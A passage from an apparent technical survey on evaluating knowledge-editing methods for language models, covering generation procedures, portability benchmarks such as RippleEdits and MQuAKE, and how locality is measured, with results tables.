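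With one edit at a time, average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 95.6 percent under the usual procedure to 38.9 percent under the stricter one. (The 96.8 and 38.5 percent in the paper's abstract are for Llama-2-7B-chat alone.) Efficacy also fell sharply on the older datasets, ZsRE (from 95.6 to 43.8 percent) and CounterFact (from 96.5 to 55.7 percent), so difficult new questions can't be the main cause. Generalization on QAEdit fell from 77.9 to 35.1 percent.

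To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the four settings separately, using Llama-3-8B, 3,000 questions from QAEdit and every method except MEND. The averages over the five methods show how the score falls as the settings become stricter one after another:

| Procedure | Average efficacy |
|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to target length, matching tokens | 97.1% |
| With an instruction before the question | 80.5% |
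| With free generation as well | 61.3% |
| With a judge instead of matching tokens | 54.6% |
| With the model stopping by itself | 34.4% |

The effect of each setting depends on the others. When the model receives the bare question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowers the score by only 4 points if the evaluator still cuts off the output at the right length. Letting the model stop by itself then lowers it by another 61 points. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the words of the answer and its length, but for the exact question used in the edit, revealing the length matters far more than revealing the words.

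The reason is that many edited models give the target answer and then keep generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another gave the target answer, "April 1st", and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count both repetition and contradiction as incorrect. A low score under the stricter procedure can therefore mean that a model lacks the new answer, or that it gives the answer but keeps generating text after it. Both are failures for users, but a developer would have to fix them differently.

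### Why GRACE and WISE fall furthest

The methods' scores on QAEdit, averaged over the models, differ much more under the stricter procedure:

| Method | Usual procedure, one edit | Stricter procedure, one edit | Stricter procedure, 1,000 successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 92.9% | 61.0% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 91.5% | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| MEND | 92.3% | 43.9% | 0.0% |
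| WISE | 96.2% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| GRACE | 99.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse in GRACE's and WISE's scores mainly to wrong text that the models generate after a correct answer. Their controlled tests support this for WISE. With the instruction placed before the question, the judge accepted 48 percent of WISE's answers when the output was cut off at the length of the target answer, but only 11 percent when the model stopped on its own.

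GRACE fails for a different reason. With the same instruction, it passed on 0.3 percent of questions even when the output ended at the target length, so extra text can't explain the failure. GRACE looks up its stored edits using the model's internal representation of the input. A few added words probably change that representation enough that the lookup finds no edit, and the original model answers instead. Teacher forcing partly hides this failure. With the instruction, GRACE still scored 41 percent under teacher forcing, even though the original model had answered all of these questions wrong, compared with 4 percent in free generation.

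This also helps explain why GRACE could rank first for efficacy in HalluEditBench, where the test question was the same as the edit question. Rankings can reverse when the test procedure changes, which matters to anyone choosing a method by its published rank.

### From one edit to a thousand

A developer who keeps a model up to date would make each new edit to the already edited model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits in this way, using QAEdit questions that all three models had originally failed, and tested the models after the last one. Average efficacy under the stricter procedure was 9.3 percent. They say this average excludes FT-M, but their results give that figure only when FT-M is included. The other five methods average about 3 percent.

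FT-M degrades least because it optimizes the current weights at every step. MEND's editor was trained on the original model, so the updates it predicts no longer suit the model once it has changed. ROME and MEMIT rely on statistics from the original model, and these also become outdated as the model changes.

In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Efficacy on the first batch started high and then fell sharply, so later edits were damaging earlier ones. New edits also became less effective. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but hurt FT-M, which did best with one edit at a time. Neither reached 30 percent on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits.

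The result also depends on when the model is tested. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) found that models edited with WISE usually gave the target answer immediately after an edit but often no longer gave it after 1,000 edits. A test right after each edit measures only whether that edit worked, so finding out whether it lasted requires another test at the end.

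### Text before the question

Questions in a conversation usually follow other text, so Park and colleagues built CHED, a benchmark that puts a sentence before each edit's prompt. They took 21,782 facts from CounterFact and used Wikidata to find words connected with the subject, the old answer or the target answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote a short sentence using each word. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the preceding sentence might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation.

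Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and applied their rule that the output must contain the target answer and omit the old one:

| Text before the prompt | Efficacy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| A sentence with a word related to the target answer | 88.0% |
| A sentence with a word related to the subject | 82.2% |
| A sentence with a word related to the old answer | 72.7% |
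| A sentence with the old answer itself | 46.4% |

Scores fall most when the preceding text contains the old answer, though the marking rule may exaggerate the effect. After a sentence about Jordan's basketball career, a model could give soccer as his profession and still mention basketball, and the rule would count this as a failure. The FIBA sentence mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the old answer.

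A comparison with random text confirms that the content of the added words matters, not just their presence. In a separate test with the sentence in the user's turn of a chat, efficacy was 74 percent with words related to the old answer, 85 percent with random words in their place and 87 percent with random sentences. Without the chat format, efficacy with the related words was 87 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that chat models give extra weight to what the user has written.

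These sentences are deliberately difficult, because Park and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the words and picked the one that lowered efficacy most when the words related to the old answer. The 18-point drop therefore shows how much an unfavourable context can lower efficacy, not how much an average conversation would. Context can also help a model pass without an edit. The unedited Llama-3 model passed 40 percent of the time when the target answer appeared in the preceding sentence, compared with 1.3 percent when nothing came before the prompt.

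An editing method can be designed to handle such contexts. CoRE, which Park and colleagues developed from MEMIT, computes each edit with several different texts in front of the prompt and penalizes differences between the resulting internal representations. Efficacy rose from 72.7 to 83.1 percent after a sentence related to the old answer, but was only 55.4 percent when the sentence contained the old answer itself.

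### How the field responded

In March 2025, EasyEdit added the procedure from the Mirage study alongside its existing teacher-forced one. In May 2025, Yao, Chen and colleagues noted in a progress report on the field that AlphaEdit reached 91 percent on paraphrases after successive edits to Llama-3-8B, but that the text edited models generate in practice remained unsatisfactory.

Some work from 2026 treats free generation as a main measure. Jung and colleagues, for example, report results under both teacher forcing and free generation. After successive edits on MQuAKE, a dataset built for questions that combine several facts, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 91 percent under teacher forcing and 60 percent under free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 99 and 20 percent. Jung and colleagues' own method, GLIME, also trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies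 to unrelated prompts, to preserve its general ability to write. On the Llama model, GLIME's efficacy was 94 percent under teacher forcing and 83 percent under free generation.

When Qwen generated freely, AlphaEdit did better on paraphrases (39 percent) than on the original prompts (20 percent), the reverse of what one would expect. Jung and colleagues made the edits with incomplete sentences for the model to finish, but wrote the paraphrases as questions. A chat model may handle questions better, in which case the 20 percent partly reflects the format of the prompt.

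Gu and colleagues point out that the papers introducing AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit all still use teacher forcing. UltraEdit appears in EasyEdit's news for June 2025, three months after the stricter procedure does. A new method's reported efficacy of 95 percent may therefore be a teacher-forced score, so readers have to check how it was measured.

### Settings to choose and report

To find out how an edited model will behave in use, an evaluator should first run the unedited model on the edit questions and their paraphrases. The evaluator can then either keep only the questions the unedited model fails or report its score beside the edited model's. Scores on the full set are hard to interpret without this baseline.

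The edited model should generate its answers freely and stop by itself. The evaluator should report the stop tokens and the maximum length, because a model that returns to the old answer within 50 tokens may not do so within 10. Teacher-forced scores are still useful for comparison with older papers if they are labeled as teacher-forced.

A reasonable minimum set of inputs is the bare question, the question after an ordinary instruction, and the question after related text in the user's turn. These scores should appear separately, because an average could make a method like GRACE look uniformly mediocre when it works on the exact edit question and fails almost everywhere else.

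Exact match takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it misses correct answers that are worded differently, which a judge model can recognize. An evaluator who uses a judge model should publish its name and instructions and compare a sample of its marks with human marks. Counting endless repetition separately from wrong answers also helps.

The evaluator should make close to the number of edits the developer expects to make, and include a single-edit score for comparison. The evaluator should also report whether the edits were made one after another or all at once, and whether the model was tested after each edit or only at the end. The margin of error depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and an efficacy of 60 percent, it is about 3 percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points over another method may be due to chance.

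## Testing what follows from the edited fact

After an edit, a model may answer "University of Michigan" when asked where Watts Humphrey studied but still place his student years in Dublin. Yao and colleagues credit Jacques Thibodeau with pointing out that evaluators need to check whether editing methods can handle what follows from an edited fact.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Thibodeau examined ROME in 2022, mostly on GPT-2, using an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model wrote as if the tower were in Rome as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt was about Rome and didn't name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower in Paris.

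This fits how ROME works. The edit changes only what the model retrieves for the Eiffel Tower's key, and a prompt about the city of Rome produces a different key. Connecting Rome with the tower would take a second edit.

An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. Thibodeau edited a model to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model gave English when the prompt named her, but French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

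These are individual examples from small models. They prove that an edit can fail in this way but not how often it does.

### Portability and its three tests

Yao and colleagues turned the idea into a score. Portability has the same form as efficacy but uses different questions:

$$\text{Portability} = \frac{1}{|P(E)|}\sum_{(q',\,a')\in P(E)}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_a P^*(a\mid q')=a'\right]$$

$P(E)$ is a set of questions whose answers depend on the edits in $E$. For each question, $a'$ is the correct answer after the edit. The correct answer to a paraphrase is always the target answer, but the correct answer to a question in $P(E)$ can be something else, such as Ann Arbor.

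One test refers to the subject by another name. For the Humphrey edit, the question could be which university Watts S. Humphrey attended. Yao and colleagues took alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4 write synonyms for subjects they could not find there. Some of these names are much harder to recognize than one with an added initial. The gene PRDM16, for example, becomes "PR domain containing 16".

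Another test reverses the relation, as Thibodeau did with Rome. The Humphrey edit can't be tested this way because "Who attended the University of Michigan?" has far too many correct answers. Yao and colleagues therefore selected relations such as spouse and parent by hand. One of their edits changes the father of Nebaioth, a biblical figure, from Ishmael to Babur, and the reversed question asks who Babur's son is. But Babur, the first Mughal emperor, had several sons, so a model that answers "Humayun" instead of "Nebaioth" fails the test even though its answer is correct.

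The remaining test requires one further step of reasoning, as in the question about the city where Humphrey lived as a student. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write such questions by combining the edit with a fact about the new answer, such as that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor. They kept a question only if the tested model could already supply the connecting fact, and people then checked the results. This filter was lenient, since the correct answer only had to be among the model's ten most likely. A model that ranked Ann Arbor tenth would pass, and could then fail the question because its recall of the connecting fact was weak.

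The tests contain 293 questions with another name, 385 reversed questions and 1,037 questions with a further step, all built on ZsRE. GPT-J's scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | Efficacy | Another name | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
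| T-Patcher | 97.1 | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| SERAC | 90.2 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.7 | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |

SERAC falls from 90 percent efficacy to below 20 percent on all three tests. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to its small separate model and to its classifier, which can fail to connect the question about Humphrey's city with the stored edit. With GPT-J, the separate model had only 162 million parameters, so it may not contain the University of Michigan's location.

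IKE leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt, together with examples of other edits. It does best on reversed relations, probably because the model can read a fact in the prompt in either direction. It reaches only 55 percent on questions that require a further step. Since the prompt contains the edit, most of these failures must come from something other than a missing edit, such as trouble combining two facts. ROME's 51 percent looks weak next to its 99 percent efficacy, but it is only four points below IKE's score.

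The columns cover different sets of edits, which may be why fine-tuning does better with another name than with the original question. Yao and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model on these tests, so it is hard to tell how much of ROME's 46 percent on reversed relations comes from the edit, especially as Thibodeau's reversed prompts failed every time.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced a broader set of tests, called RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They use "ripple effects" to mean changes in other facts that logically follow from the edited fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead uses the term for unwanted side effects.

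RippleEdits has 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions, all about facts within two steps of the edit. The running example in the paper gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The same six kinds of test can apply to Humphrey:

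| Test | After Prince gets a new sibling | After Humphrey gets a new university |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | The University of Michigan's alumni include Humphrey |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The university that Humphrey attended is in Ann Arbor |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The author of *Managing the Software Process* attended the University of Michigan |
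| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe | Watts S. Humphrey attended the University of Michigan |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | Humphrey still attended any other universities that he attended before |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Humphrey's birthplace is the same |

The two compositionality tests differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the question names Humphrey and the model has to continue from his university to its city. In the second, the model has to identify Humphrey from his book before it can use the edit. The preservation and relation specificity tests cover facts that should not change.

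A model passes a question if a name for the correct answer appears in the first 20 tokens it generates. Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues removed edits that had not worked and questions that relied on facts the model did not know. For Humphrey, they would first check that the model knew where the University of Michigan was. For LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, this filter removed more than half the questions about recent facts but only 13 percent of those about popular subjects.

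For ROME, MEMIT and MEND, average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of edits. These averages combine very different scores on the individual tests. After MEMIT edited popular facts in GPT-2, the model averaged 50 percent, but it scored 100 percent on subject aliasing and preservation, 45 and 21 percent on the two compositionality tests, 24 percent on relation specificity and only 7 percent on logical generalization.

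Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before each question, in a sentence that began with "Imagine that". With LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. On the random facts, it scored 82.5 percent, compared with 48.7 for ROME. This method has an advantage here because the benchmark's prompt always contains the relevant edit. In real use, a system with thousands of edits would first have to find the right one.

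Scores on subject aliasing were at least 87 percent in every setting, whereas Yao and colleagues measured 37 percent for ROME and 28 percent for MEMIT on a similar test. The filter probably explains much of the gap, because it removes failed edits and facts that the model did not know. The marking rule may also contribute, since it accepts the answer anywhere in the 20 tokens.

Most failed answers differed from the original ones. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in about 20 percent of them, declined to answer in 45 percent and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest. For Humphrey's city, these would be answers like "Dublin", "unknown" and "Lyon". Only the first suggests that the edit did not affect the related fact. The other two mean that the edit changed the old answer without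 producing the right one.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) calls RippleEdits the most widely used benchmark for ripple effects. However, the benchmark scores a method only on the edits that succeeded, which makes methods difficult to compare. Suppose method A succeeds on 20 of 100 edits, and the model then answers a related question correctly for 15 of those 20. Method A scores 75 percent. If method B succeeds on 90 edits and the model answers the related question correctly for 54 of them, method B scores only 60 percent, even though it updated the related fact more than three times as often.

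This happened in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applied RippleEdits to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Out of 100 edits to popular facts, between 18 and 99 passed the initial check, depending on the conditions. The paper warns against comparing the scores without accounting for this difference. An evaluator can avoid the problem by also reporting the related answers as a share of all attempted edits, which in the example would be 15 percent for method A and 54 percent for method B.

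### MQuAKE and its faulty labels

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. A three-step question about Humphrey would ask which country his university's home city is in. The model has to identify the university, then the city, then the country. The edit changes the correct answer from Ireland to the United States.

The dataset's chains were built from Wikidata, using 37 relations and common subjects. GPT-3.5 then wrote three versions of each question. The subset most researchers use has 3,000 cases, 1,000 each for chains of two, three and four steps. Its edits insert false claims. A separate set of 1,868 cases covers facts that really changed over time.

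A case counts as correct if the model answers any one of the three versions correctly, which makes the test easier than it looks. If a model had a 20 percent chance of answering each version correctly and the results were independent, it would pass 49 percent of cases (1 − 0.8³). In practice the results are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

Even with three attempts, edited models did badly. GPT-J answered 43.4 percent of the questions before editing but only 7.6 percent after ROME edited it. ROME did far better on Yao and colleagues' questions, but those had fewer steps and used different facts, so the scores are not directly comparable.

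*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers an explanation for such failures. The model retrieves a fact in its earlier layers when a question names the subject, but tends to retrieve it in later layers when it first has to work out who the subject is. ROME and similar methods use direct questions to make their edits and mainly change the earlier layers. If a question identifies Humphrey only by his book, the model may therefore retrieve his university from layers that the edit did not change. This could also explain the answers about Danielle Darrieux. The paper's method, IFMET, edits both early and later layers.

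Many later researchers relied on MQuAKE alone, so its errors affected a whole line of work. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 33 or 76 percent of its cases were faulty, depending on how the dataset is used.

The 33 percent figure applies when a researcher makes all the edits in the 3,000-case subset at once. An edit from one case can then change a fact that another case treats as unchanged, so the expected answer to the second case is wrong. This affects 998 cases, compared with 14 when the researcher makes 100 edits.

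The 76 percent comes from the set of real changes over time, when a researcher makes the edits for 100 cases and also scores the unedited cases. In the 3,000-case subset, for example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while the answer to another depends on his real citizenship. Most researchers, including MQuAKE's creators, avoided this problem by scoring only the edited cases. Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should score both edited and unedited cases, because a method could otherwise do well by applying its edits too widely.

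Another fault, which doesn't depend on the number of edits, is that in 672 of the 3,000 cases all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one case is meant to test the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three questions are about Mohler's own religion. If an edit gives Mohler a new employer, a model that reads the questions correctly should still give its old answer.

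ROME would still score poorly without these errors. Even if it had failed all 672 of these cases, removing them would raise its score only from 7.6 to about 10 percent. The errors matter more for stronger methods. Zhong and colleagues' own method, GWalk, stores the edits as a graph of facts and looks them up one step at a time. With 1,000 edited cases and Vicuna-7B, it scored 36 percent on the original subset and 57 percent on the corrected one. MeLLo, the method from the original MQuAKE paper, stores edits as sentences and scored about 14 percent on both.

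### Portability in 2025 and 2026

*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) tested ten methods, including ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE, on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. It made all the edits in a dataset one after another and tested the model only at the end. The model generated its answers freely, and an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in the first 30 tokens. Only WISE showed any portability, at about 10 percent.

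For ROME, MEMIT and MEND, this is weak evidence about related facts, because their efficacy was close to zero by the end and the edits themselves were gone. GRACE is more informative, because it still gave the target answer to more than 90 percent of the edit questions but had almost no portability. A model edited with GRACE could thus name Humphrey's new university but usually couldn't answer questions that depended on it.

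He and colleagues conclude that developers should leave the weights alone and supply new facts in the prompt when a question needs them. Other results from 2025 support this only in part. Zhong and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with the largest number of edits, on a version of the corrected MQuAKE that suits both kinds of method. Of two methods that look up the edits, GWalk answered 47 percent of the held-out edited questions and MeLLo answered 13 percent.

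Researchers have also built editing methods specifically for longer chains. *CaKE* (2025) tests one of them on MQuAKE and measures accuracy at each step as well as on the whole question. In the 2026 work on masked diffusion models, these models scored within or above the range of conventional LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 models on RippleEdits. The models differed in which edits passed the first check, so that result does not establish that masked diffusion models handle the consequences of an edit better.

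### When the consequences are undetermined

All these tests need an answer key, but for many consequences of an edit, the correct answer can't be determined. If Humphrey attended the University of Michigan, his university is in Ann Arbor. He probably lived there too, but he could have commuted from another town. He may or may not have taken the same degree, and who his friends were can't be inferred from the edit.

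*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects this difficulty with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should change their beliefs in response to new information. Its example is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which one that is.

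The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. Two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A surprising answer after an edit might therefore follow reasonably from a belief the evaluator did not know the model had.

Existing datasets contain questions whose expected answers don't follow from the edited fact. One of the handwritten samples that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 changes Armand Trousseau's field to jazz. The new question says that Trousseau formed a band at college and asks whom its members all admired. The expected answer is Miles Davis, although many jazz musicians admire someone else.

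Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that a new sibling should not change. Yet one of their logical rules states that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe becomes Prince's brother and the two have different mothers, then Prince's mother, Carminowe's mother or the assumption that they are full brothers must change, and the edit does not determine which. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their questions by hand and found all of them meaningful. However, they were checking whether an answer was of the right type, such as a person for a question about a sibling, which would not catch a consequence that does not follow from the edit.

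Hase and colleagues suggest using probabilities in place of a single correct answer. Suppose that 30 percent of people who studied at the University of Michigan became engineers, compared with 10 percent of those who studied at Trinity College. (These figures are invented.) An edit that leaves a 5 percent chance that Humphrey went to Trinity should give the following probability that he was an engineer:

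$$P(\text{engineer}) = \sum_u P(\text{engineer}\mid u)\,P(u) = 0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.29$$

Here $u$ ranges over the universities he might have attended. If the two universities' probabilities before the edit were swapped, the earlier figure would be 0.11. The edit should make engineering more likely, but not certain.

For a real model, nobody knows all the probabilities in this formula. Hase and colleagues therefore created a simplified world from Wikidata facts, in which a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model supplied the probabilities that a rational reasoner would assign after each edit.

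The edited language model always gave the new fact. But when the edit should also have changed its most likely answer to a related question, it answered correctly only 1 percent of the time. In one example, a woman's new university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model was small and could not do some basic logic even before the edits. The 1 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

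Evaluators can avoid most of the difficulty by testing only strict entailments, which are consequences that must be true if the edit and certain other facts are true. Hase and colleagues distinguish their probable consequences from the certain ones that RippleEdits and MQuAKE aim to test. For Humphrey, the evaluator would ask which city his university is in, but not where he lived. Before the edit, the evaluator would also check that the model could name Ann Arbor as the home of the University of Michigan, and would not count a correct tenth guess as knowledge. If the edited model then answered "Dublin", it would have failed, regardless of what the edit makes probable about the rest of Humphrey's life.

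This reply works for the tests but gives up part of the original aim. Many of the consequences that matter to users are only probable, and a method could pass every strict test and still handle those badly. Even strict consequences depend on other facts staying fixed. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome puts it in Italy only if Rome stays in Italy, an assumption any sensible evaluator would make but that is not part of the edit.

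An evaluator can learn more from a strict test by scoring each step separately. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses two-step questions from MQuAKE to score GPT-J on the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question. If the model still answers that Humphrey went to the University of Michigan and that the university is in Ann Arbor, but answers "Dublin" to the combined question, it has failed to connect the two facts. If it no longer gives the university's correct location, the edit has damaged a fact that it should have left unchanged.

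## Testing that everything else stayed the same

The Humphrey edit should change the answers that depend on where Watts Humphrey studied and leave all others unchanged. Evaluators usually check that other answers stayed the same by asking a few short questions about unrelated facts, and scores tend to be high after a single edit. With GPT-J on ZsRE, Yao and colleagues measured locality above 99 percent for both ROME and MEMIT. Both methods do far worse when the prompt mentions the edited subject, and after hundreds of edits they can leave a model unable to write a sentence.

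### Two scores called locality

Yao and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers as the unedited model did:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{q\in O}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=f(q)\right]$$

The symbols are those of the scope rule and, as there, the answers don't have to be true. Many evaluators, however, compare the edited model with the dataset's answer $a_q$, which gives a different score:

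$$\text{Dataset accuracy} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{q\in O}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=a_q\right]$$

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 unrelated questions, and the unedited model gives the dataset's answer to 80 of them. After the edit, the model gets 10 of those 80 wrong but gets 10 others right. It is still wrong on the remaining 110 questions, but 55 of its wrong answers have changed. Accuracy against the dataset is 40 percent before and after the edit, but the model has kept only 125 of its 200 answers, so its locality by the first formula is 62.5 percent.

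The unedited model's score usually shows which formula an evaluator used, because it is always 100 percent if the formula measures agreement with that model's own answers. Ren and colleagues list a locality of 57 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any edit and 23 percent after editing with ROME, so their score must be accuracy against a dataset. A reader who saw only the 23 percent might wrongly conclude that ROME had changed 77 percent of the answers.

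The two formulas agree if the evaluator keeps only questions to which the unedited model already gives the dataset's answer. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the side effects of editing, includes this condition in its definition. The test then covers fewer questions, and the evaluator has to select them again for each model.

Some work on long series of edits, such as *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), compares the model after each batch with the model just before that batch, not with the original. Small changes can then add up unnoticed. If each batch changes a random 1 percent of the answers and none of them change back, every step scores 99 percent, but after 100 batches only about 37 percent of the original answers remain (0.99¹⁰⁰).

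### Neighbouring subjects

The choice of questions can affect the locality score as much as the formula does. ZsRE's unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, while CounterFact's are about neighbouring subjects. T-Patcher, applied to GPT-J, scored 96 percent for locality on ZsRE and 8 percent on CounterFact.

For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, Montesquieu is a neighbour because his native language was also French. The edit could wrongly make the model treat him as a native English speaker too. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbours for which the edited model gives the correct answer (French) a higher probability than the new one (English). Meng and colleagues combine it with the scores for efficacy and paraphrases in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is very low. Scores of 100, 90 and 20 percent have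 an ordinary average of 70 percent but a harmonic mean of 42 percent.

### When the prompt mentions the edit

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes using ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it favoured related words such as "Vatican". The paper calls such edits "loud facts". CounterFact's neighbour prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they can't reveal this problem.

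Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each neighbour prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, after one edit at a time, were as follows:

| Model | Neighbour prompt alone | After a sentence stating the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
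| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model loses 20 points when the sentence is added, possibly because language models tend to repeat recent words. The added sentence therefore explains part of each edited model's drop, but all three edited models lose more than 20 points. ROME is 4 points below the unedited model on the plain prompts and 30 points below it on the longer ones. The gap grows from 1 point to 23 for MEMIT, and only from 4 to 9 for FT-L. FT-L is therefore joint last of the three methods on the plain prompts and first on the longer ones, though it handles paraphrases less well than ROME and MEMIT.

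The neighbourhood score looks at only two possible answers, so a rise in "Vatican" would escape it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

$P(w)$ is the probability that the unedited model gives to token $w$, and $P^*(w)$ is the edited model's. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Adding the sentence multiplied the divergence by about 11 for MEMIT, 5 for ROME and 1.6 for FT-L. Both models receive the same prompt, so a tendency they share equally does not add to the divergence.

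### Other facts, distracting sentences and other tasks

Yao and colleagues included such prompts in a broader test with three levels. At the first level, they ask the model for another fact about the edited subject. If an edit turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a soccer player, the model should still give the same country for him. At the second, they state the edit before asking about a neighbour, as in CounterFact+. They used 804 CounterFact records for each of these two levels.

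The third level tests a different kind of task. After 100 successive edits, GPT-J answered questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations with two options per question, so guessing gives 50 percent. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Other facts about the subject | After a distracting sentence | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.5 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| T-Patcher | 91.5 | 17.6 | 75.0 |
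| MEMIT | 86.8 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| IKE | 84.1 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| ROME | 78.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 12.9 | 9.5 | 49.6 |

There is no score for the unedited GPT-J, but IKE and SERAC leave its weights unchanged, so their PIQA scores suggest it would get about 75 percent. ROME, MEND and fine-tuning score close to chance. ROME's locality on CounterFact was 94 percent, but that was measured after a single edit.

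Damage to the original weights can't explain SERAC's score of 39 percent after a distracting sentence. Its classifier probably detects the edit in the first sentence and sends the whole prompt, including the unrelated question, to the small separate model. T-Patcher keeps its PIQA score but does badly with the distracting sentence, so neither test can replace the other.

### Why the usual scores barely move

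*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* examined whether the common locality scores detect changes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions before any edit, and GPT-5 nano judged that only about 33 percent of the replies agreed with the dataset's answers. For the other two thirds, comparing the edited model's reply with the dataset's answer can't show whether the edit preserved the model's original answer.

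Token matching under teacher forcing gave 40.6 percent on the questions where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent on those where it didn't. Because the gap is only 3 points, the score must mostly reflect something other than whether the model has learned the fact, such as the help that teacher forcing gives. Exact match is too strict, because even when the model's answer agreed with the dataset, its wording matched only 0.5 percent of the time.

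On CounterFact, evaluators usually check which of two candidate answers the model ranks higher, as in the neighbourhood score. The unedited model ranked the dataset's answer higher in 97.6 percent of cases where its own reply agreed with the dataset, and in 81.2 percent of cases where it did not. The comparison is too lenient here, as it is for efficacy, because a model that now output German as Montesquieu's language would still pass if it ranked French above English.

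The proposed replacement uses no answer key. It compares the probabilities for the first token of the reply before and after the edit, either by KL divergence or by top-$k$ overlap. The overlap is the share of the $k$ most probable tokens that the two models have in common:

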